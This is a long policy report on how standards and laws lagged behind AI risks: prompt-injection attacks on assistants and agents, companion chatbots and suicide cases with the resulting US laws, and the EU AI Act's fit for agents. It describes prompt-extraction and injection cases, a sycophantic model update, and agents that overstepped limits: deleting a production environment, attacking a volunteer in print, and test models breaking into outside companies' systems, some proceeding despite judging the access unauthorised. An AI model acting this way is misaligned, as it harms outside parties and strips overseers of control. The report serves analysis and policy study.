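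A rule written around a particular attack might soon be out of date, while the broad definition of an adversarial attack can cover new ones. Nicholas Ridley made the same case for general wording in building regulations, but he could rely on codes of practice to supply the numbers. Nobody has yet written equivalent codes for prompt injection.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for a set of "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular kinds of AI system. Two of the five proposed overlays concern agents. In January 2026 the agency released an annotated outline of one overlay for discussion, but it was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed the agent overlays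 as proposed use cases. (The project's name changed that month because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

NIST also began gathering evidence on agents in January 2026. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* named indirect prompt injection among the risks and asked how to measure an agent's security and limit its access. NIST planned to use the answers in developing voluntary guidelines. In February, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described a new programme as support for industry-led standards and promised research and guidelines through it in the coming months.

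Another document, on how to respond when agents misbehave, mostly does not cover prompt injection. NIST and two US security agencies published it on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction.

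This distinction helps engineers because an agent that goes beyond its task on its own needs a different fix from one that an outsider has deceived. Organisations can still record an injection as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But a count of control incidents alone would miss most prompt injections, much as the FAA's reviewers near Washington missed dangerous encounters because they were looking for broken rules.

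### Three incidents and their repairs

The first recorded failure in a deployed system came three days after Willison named the problem. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got it to repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten the US president in public replies. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the case. The harm was mostly embarrassment, because the bot could only post.

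IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions in February 2023. He asked it to disregard them and repeat the text above. Microsoft blocked that wording within days, but Liu found another that worked.

A more serious case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could send an email that would later cause Copilot to leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and said it had affected no customers.

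These times cannot be compared directly with the Navy's 42 days for the Mark 14's depth error. The Navy's correction dealt with the error in every torpedo, but each of Microsoft's repairs closed one route of attack and left the model no better at separating instructions from data. A developer can therefore patch quickly for years and still have the same failure mode in its products.

### How well defences work

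Nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents between 8 March and 6 April 2025, in the largest public test of agents up to that time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 leading models. The agents worked under rules in 44 realistic settings, and an attack succeeded if it made an agent break a rule, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

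That is about 3.4 per cent of attempts, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97 per cent chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some agents are harder to fool than others. When Zou and colleagues collected the participants' strong attacks into a benchmark, the success rate was close to 100 per cent.

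Tests by NIST's AI centre show how much a result depends on the choice of attacks. The centre tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The agent resisted older attacks well, but new ones developed with the British government's AI safety institute raised the measured success rate from 11 to 81 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. NIST concluded that evaluations need to adapt as attacks change, and that repeated attempts may give a more realistic result than single ones.

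A fixed set of attacks can reveal only the weaknesses its designers already know about, and developers can train their models to resist exactly those attacks.

In a later contest, described by Dziemian and colleagues in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, participants tried to make agents do something harmful and also hide it from the user in the final reply. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The contest covered 13 leading models, and NIST analysed it with the British institute, several AI developers and the company that hosted it. Concealment matters for standards because many products rely on users to notice mistakes, which offers little protection if users see only a reassuring summary.

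Adding a second AI model to watch for attacks helps somewhat, but the attacker can try to deceive that model too. When Willison discussed the idea in 2022, someone had already written an injection that fooled both models. NIST warns that detectors may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. It also notes that new defences often look strong until other people try to break them, partly because researchers find attacking their own work slow and difficult.

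### Can anyone remove the problem?

The NCSC helped shape an ETSI standard that requires AI systems to withstand attacks. On the day ETSI adopted it, the NCSC published David C's argument that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

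The two documents are easier to reconcile if "withstand" applies to the whole system and not just the model. An email may fool a model, but ordinary software around it can stop the model from sending files to a stranger. David C recommends such safeguards because they follow fixed rules that no wording in an email can change. One simple rule, from an online discussion involving Willison, is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing the stranger could not do.

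This is a real defence, but it makes agents less useful. People want an assistant that can read an invoice and pay it, or read an invitation and update a calendar. Asking the user to approve each action keeps more of that usefulness, but users may start approving requests by reflex, as Hawley feared Patriot crews would.

### Late standards, or no remedy to require?

More than three years passed between the time prompt injection was named and the time a standard imposed even a general duty to defend against it. In that time, companies went from releasing bots that could only post replies to selling agents that read mail, write code and spend money. The formal procedure explains little of the delay, since most of it came before ETSI's specification existed, and ETSI needed only three months to turn that specification into a European Standard.

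The history of SQL injection also suggests that the lack of a fix was not the only obstacle, because developers can ignore a failure mode for years even when they know how to prevent it. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that depended on databases had dealt with it. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

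However, the documents that name prompt injection came quickly compared with those in the earlier cases. OWASP listed it within a year, while the FAA took more than 12 years to turn its advisers' finished work on safety assessments into a proposal. Standards bodies could not have required an equivalent of the parameterised query because none existed. Demanding complete resistance in 2023 would have banned almost every product in which a language model reads outside text. Requiring the filters then available might have given buyers false confidence, as Class 0 did for cladding.

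The second explanation fits the models themselves better, but it doesn't justify the lack of firmer rules on what systems may do with a model's output. Willison had described a way to limit the damage by April 2023, and NIST included the general approach in March 2025. After Northridge, officials made engineers test their own designs before a proven joint was available. A similar rule for AI could allow an agent to read untrusted text and use powerful tools only if its developer showed that independent attackers, free to change their methods, could not use the text to make the agent misuse the tools. Such tests would be expensive, and developers would have to repeat them as attacks improved.

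ETSI's provision on permissions comes closest to such a rule, but it leaves a large gap because it allows whatever access a system needs to function. An email assistant needs to read messages from strangers, search its owner's files and send replies. The product as its developer has defined it requires each of these permissions, so the assistant can comply with the provision and still have everything an attacker needs to steal the files.

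## Chatbots, self-harm and the first laws on AI companions, 2023 to 2026

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but a chatbot can also harm its user without one. In some long conversations, chatbots have gone along with a user's delusions, failed to interrupt talk of suicide, or encouraged it. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the first widely known death after such a conversation. New York's law on AI companions, the first in any American state, took effect in November 2025.

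An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a continuing relationship with the user, for example as a friend, partner or fictional character. OpenAI doesn't market its assistant ChatGPT as a companion, but many people confide in it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's legal definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it.

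### Agreeable answers and long conversations

One likely cause is training on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's responses and trains it to give more responses like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

In an invented example, an answer that questions a user's false belief scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and safety and 4 for approval, while an answer that agrees scores 5 for accuracy and safety and 9 for approval. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the questioning answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the agreeable answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes such answers more common.

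In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that using these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept the model from becoming too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

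The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. But the trial measured user approval, which had also helped to distort the training, a weakness similar to that of Newport's depth recorder. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began the release on 24 April, saw by the 27th that something was wrong, and started restoring the previous version on the 28th.

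Safeguards can also weaken during a long exchange. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, but wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so a long run of intimate or despairing messages may outweigh its training.

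### Three deaths and the evidence about them

A Belgian father of two in his thirties had become increasingly anxious about climate change. For six weeks he talked to Eliza, a chatbot that Chai Research had built on the open-source language model GPT-J. The newspaper La Libre published his widow's account on 28 March 2023. She was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. La Libre also reviewed the chat logs, and The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) reports that the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of what he would have done without it.

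Two American cases had more influence on the law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

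Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Some accounts, including the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, state as fact that ChatGPT coached him, but that claim comes from the lawsuit.

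The claims against Character.AI are also allegations, and F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent* points out that no court has established that its chatbots caused the deaths. Causation is hard to prove because people in distress often look for someone to talk to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so that rate would mean 750,000 people a week. Among so many people in distress, some deaths would follow such conversations even if chatbots had no effect.

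OpenAI has acknowledged that the safeguards failed, so that failure is much better established than its link to any particular death. Engineers can work on the failure without knowing whether that link exists.

### What the laws require

New York acted first, with rules that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May 2025 as part of the state budget, according to Pluribus News. They took effect on 5 November. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) allows companies to offer an AI companion only if they make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users and refer those users to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

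California's first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. Operators have extra duties towards users they know to be minors, including reminding them every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

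The bill was stronger before it was amended. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes as placing more substantial limits on chatbots.

Less than a year later, on 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a much stricter law named after Adam Raine. Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of it applies from 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists its main provisions:

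- **Time and memory:** By default, a child can use a companion for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The default settings also turn off lasting memory of past conversations, with some flexibility from age 16.
- **Behaviour:** Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance, or using excessive flattery.
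- **Checks:** Operators must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent audits start by January 2029, but until 2032 companies with annual revenue below $500 million need not submit or publish the results.

Other states have also passed laws. Since 2025, lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). Colorado's governor signed one in May 2026. On 28 October Hochul signed a second New York law, which requires age checks. It also bars chatbots from leading minors to believe that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with them, according to *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (Geo News, 2026).

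The federal government has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The inquiry gathers information but does not set rules. On 30 April 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off AI companions, but by mid-June the full Senate had not scheduled a vote.

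European authorities have mostly relied on broader laws. In February 2023, before the Belgian death became public, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither measure specifies what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide.

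### The lag, and the part lawsuits played

| Step | Date | Time since the first reported death |
|---|---|---|
| La Libre reports the Belgian death | 28 March 2023 | – |
| New York's first law signed | May 2025 | About 2 years 1 month |
| OpenAI describes weakening safeguards | 26 August 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| New York's first law in force | 5 November 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| SB 243 in force | 1 January 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
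| Most of Adam's Law in force | 1 July 2027 | 4 years 3 months |

New York's law, the first written for AI companions, took effect 953 days after the first reported death. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) mentions a death in 2020 after chatbot use, but gives no details of the chatbot. Britain's rule for new buildings took effect 685 days after the Ronan Point collapse. New York's law had the advantage of applying immediately to products already in use.

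Lawmakers moved faster after the lawsuits than after the Belgian report. Hochul signed New York's first law about seven months after Garcia sued, and Newsom signed Adam's Law 380 days after the Raines sued. The lawsuits added detailed accounts of chatbots' messages to the public record, and the parents campaigned for new rules. Tulfo and Liu write that the high-profile cases helped prompt the wave of state bills.

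Lawsuits are less useful for establishing what went wrong, because a settlement ends a case before a court decides it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five families' cases, but F-NEWS, citing Reuters, reported in October that the settlements were neither final nor paid.

By then Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, on 12 October. It blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Besides facing lawsuits, the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs. It expected to complete a court-supervised sale by early December and said it would close the platform if no workable bid emerged, the Los Angeles Times reported. The families may have to wait for their money along with other creditors.

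### Testing a long conversation

Neither New York's first law nor California's SB 243 defines a test of safe behaviour in long conversations. New York requires "reasonable efforts", and California asks operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but neither law specifies how long a test conversation should be or how often a chatbot must respond safely. California's yearly reports will count referrals to crisis services. If a chatbot referred a user to a hotline and gave an unsafe answer 100 messages later, the report would include the referral but not the unsafe answer.

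The audits in Adam's Law might eventually lead to a common test. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, an earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to develop auditing standards. The official digest of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), mentions audits but no such standards.

OpenAI has published results from its own tests. In October 2025 it compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. Software scored how often the responses met the company's own guidelines:

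| Subject of the conversations | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the estimate does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

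Clinicians found that the newer model gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers on self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o. But they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Anyone writing a standard would have to settle some of those disagreements before setting a pass mark.

Later results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that recent updates had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, the improvement was 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A rate above 95 per cent cannot rise by half, so the 2026 figure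 must come from a harder test or a different measure. OpenAI's models have probably improved a good deal, but its figures do not show how often they still fail or how they compare with other companies' models.

### Objections to the laws

The weak evidence on causation is a stronger argument against some rules than others. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line imposes little burden and makes sense even if chatbots have caused no deaths. A two-hour daily limit restricts the user more, so it needs better evidence. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* notes that lawmakers have regulated few technologies so soon after release. That is a reason to revise the stricter rules as evidence improves, but the early laws required little that the larger companies were not already doing. For example, OpenAI was already training ChatGPT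 to refer users to hotlines.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because a company has to know which users are children to protect them. Adam's Law makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the child protections. Eichen and Leong explain that an app can usually rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system, which reveals little. On the web, operators may need to use facial analysis or identity documents, though California's draft rules also allow cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor. The GUARD Act would require every chatbot user to have an account and verify their age.

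Telling parents about a threat of self-harm may also discourage some teenagers from confiding in a chatbot. Adam's Law partly accounts for this. When a threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Some users would lose something they value. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) acknowledges that companions can offer support and comfort. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance may make them colder towards lonely children. Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticised the "vague language" of New York's second law and said that safety should not cut children off from tools that help them learn. The concern is reasonable, because the law bars a chatbot from appearing to be an authority figure or to have a professional relationship with a minor, which might apply to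 a tutoring program. However, OpenAI supported Adam's Law and said it preserved access to useful tools.

Some bereaved parents think the laws are too weak. Lori and Avery Schott, whose daughter died by suicide, told Colorado lawmakers that their bill would create a "false sense of safety" and help technology companies avoid liability. A crisis protocol could give parents false confidence if nobody tests whether it works late in a conversation.

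The newer laws also concentrate on children, although the first reported death was of a man in his thirties. New York's first law and SB 243 require crisis referrals for users of any age, but the limits on flattery and emotional reliance in Adam's Law would not protect adults unless the operator chose to apply the child protections to everyone.

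## AI agents and the European AI Act, 2021 to 2026

New York wrote its chatbot rules directly into statute, and they took effect about six months after the governor signed them. The European Union's AI Act follows a longer process, in which the law states broad requirements and standards committees then work out how companies can meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The first harmonised standard for it appeared in 2026, the same year the EU postponed the duties that depend most on such standards. By then companies were selling AI agents, which the Act's drafters did not have in mind, and models being tested at three developers had broken into other organisations' computers.

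### How the Act divides the work

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their purpose. Some do jobs on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that provide them must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a given product.

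Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap, in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies.
2. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard must wait until the last step is complete to gain what the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls a legal presumption of conformity. As with Britain's building codes, a company may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

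A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and agents. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of a model acting outside human control. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. This chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers under it since 2 August 2026. The late standards therefore delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

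### The missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply that month, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt even if the committee had met the new deadline. By September 2025, the committee expected to deliver only its first standards in the second half of 2026.

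In a presentation to national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat gave three reasons for the delay. The subject was technically complex and had no earlier standards to build on. Members from more than 20 countries had to agree, including large and small companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities. Interest in the work had also brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. All three reasons are believable, and the second is a consequence of using a process that no single company controls. The Commission's timing probably added to the delay. It sent its first request 14 months before the Act was published, so the committee began drafting standards for a law that politicians were still negotiating.

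In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up delayed standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They called these measures exceptional and temporary, and kept the consultation open to everyone.

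The shortcut saves time by giving most members less influence over the text. Openness was already a concern. In November 2026 European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

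### Postponing the duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, Euronews (2025) reported. Under its plan, the duties for listed uses such as recruitment would start some time after the standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This was safer because, under the Commission's plan, delays in the standards committees could have delayed the duties by the same amount.

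Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the old duties would have applied.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | 2 years 1 month |
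| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First deadline for standards | April 2025 | 4 years |
| First harmonised standard cited | October 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| Duties apply to listed uses | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties apply to products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The regulation's preamble gives late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the argument that these two problems together would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. Without a standard, a small company would have had to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in different countries might have judged that guess differently.

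The standards are voluntary, though, and the Act's requirements could have applied without them. After the Northridge earthquake, requiring engineers to test their own designs largely halted new welded steel frames for a time. That pause was tolerable because developers could use other structures. European lawmakers were not willing to risk a similar pause in AI. As a result, job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

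The Act treats systems already on the market more leniently. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same system without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities face stricter terms. The British amendment of 1970 also spared existing buildings, but it did not let builders keep building new blocks to the old design indefinitely.

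### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October, so the Commission's check took about three months. A company that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

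Article 17 concerns how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle among the topics the standard covers. These are useful, but a company that documents its work well can still sell an inaccurate or insecure product. The planned standards on risk management and cybersecurity deal more directly with whether a system is safe.

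The committee has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published ones include reports on data quality and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. These may help companies but don't give them the legal presumption.

### Agents that exceeded their task

An AI agent may pursue its assigned task by taking actions that nobody authorised, a failure that the Act's drafters had little reason to consider in 2021.

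Two early cases involved agents in ordinary use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 an agent built with the tool OpenClaw proposed a change to a software project. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him.

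The cases that drew governments' attention happened during testing. Developers test whether their models can break into computers to learn what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in such a test reached the internet without permission. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test.

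The models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, records that no customer data was stolen.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI connected the break-in to its models. It disclosed its role the next day, eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in its timeline.

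Anthropic then searched its own records. It halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. The earliest incident dated from April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software published by a model ran on 15 real systems.

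Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a similar test.

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their incidents differently. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company found that most of them wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. One stopped when it recognised a real system, while another carried on after concluding that its target was probably real. At OpenAI, some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the access was probably unauthorised, and went ahead anyway. A future rule requiring developers to check that test environments are sealed might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would have helped less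 at OpenAI, where the models worked around the controls.

The models were asked to attack computers, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a product on sale would do the same. They also do not count as a "first failure in service" if the term is read strictly. Counting from the Kiro outage, about a year had passed by December 2026 without a European standard written for agents.

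### Where the Act fits agents badly

Many agents fall outside the high-risk rules because those rules depend on what a provider intends a system to do. Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a general coding agent like Kiro would probably not count as high-risk, whatever damage it could cause. But under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a company can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk job among several linked agents, because regulators will assess them as one system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

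For agents that do qualify, Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Act applies in principle but falls short in practice. Its accuracy requirement assumes that an output is either right or wrong. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. The Act's approach to privacy assumes that a provider can check a fixed set of data before release, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works.

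Gardhouse and Oueslati's most serious criticism is of the Act's rules on human oversight. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has placed or restore the files it has deleted. The Act also relies mainly on a person's attention. Gardhouse and Oueslati would put more weight on automatic logging and on software that detects unusual behaviour, and Hawley's experience with Patriot crews supports their view.

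Critics also object to how the Act divides responsibility for misuse. Developers of the most advanced models must consider misuse, but a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has only general cybersecurity duties. The Act's examples of attacks do not include prompt injection.

Much of this could be fixed without changing the law. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the unfinished harmonised standards to explain how the requirements for oversight, data management and accuracy apply to agents. They also want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to issue guidance on what developers must do about loss of control. The delay has one advantage, since a standard finished on time in April 2025 would probably have barely covered agents. But the emergency procedure leaves less room for new subjects, and comments about agents submitted during consultation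 may have to wait for a second edition.

Official work on AI agents under the Act is at an early stage. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents and AI companions as possible topics for future advice (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The research exemption

The Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and exempts research. It is therefore disputed whether the Act covers a model that breaks into a real company during a test.

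Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that there was no clear consensus on whether the Act covers models before they reach the market. He described the Act as product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to a model that nobody has sold yet. Some lawyers go further and argue that it covers only models already on the market.

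The Commission disagrees, but its explanations differ. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said, more narrowly, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

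The narrower view is easier to defend because it leaves ordinary research alone and still covers harm to outsiders. But its duties would begin only after containment had failed, too late to require better containment. The broader view avoids this problem but is harder to reconcile with the exemption. The main OpenAI model involved was for internal research only, while Anthropic's incidents included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which were not just research models. The argument for exempting those two therefore seems weaker.

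In September a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers are sufficient but thinks the office needs more staff, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting a model's market access one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a developer can say it has shut the model down and is now using another.

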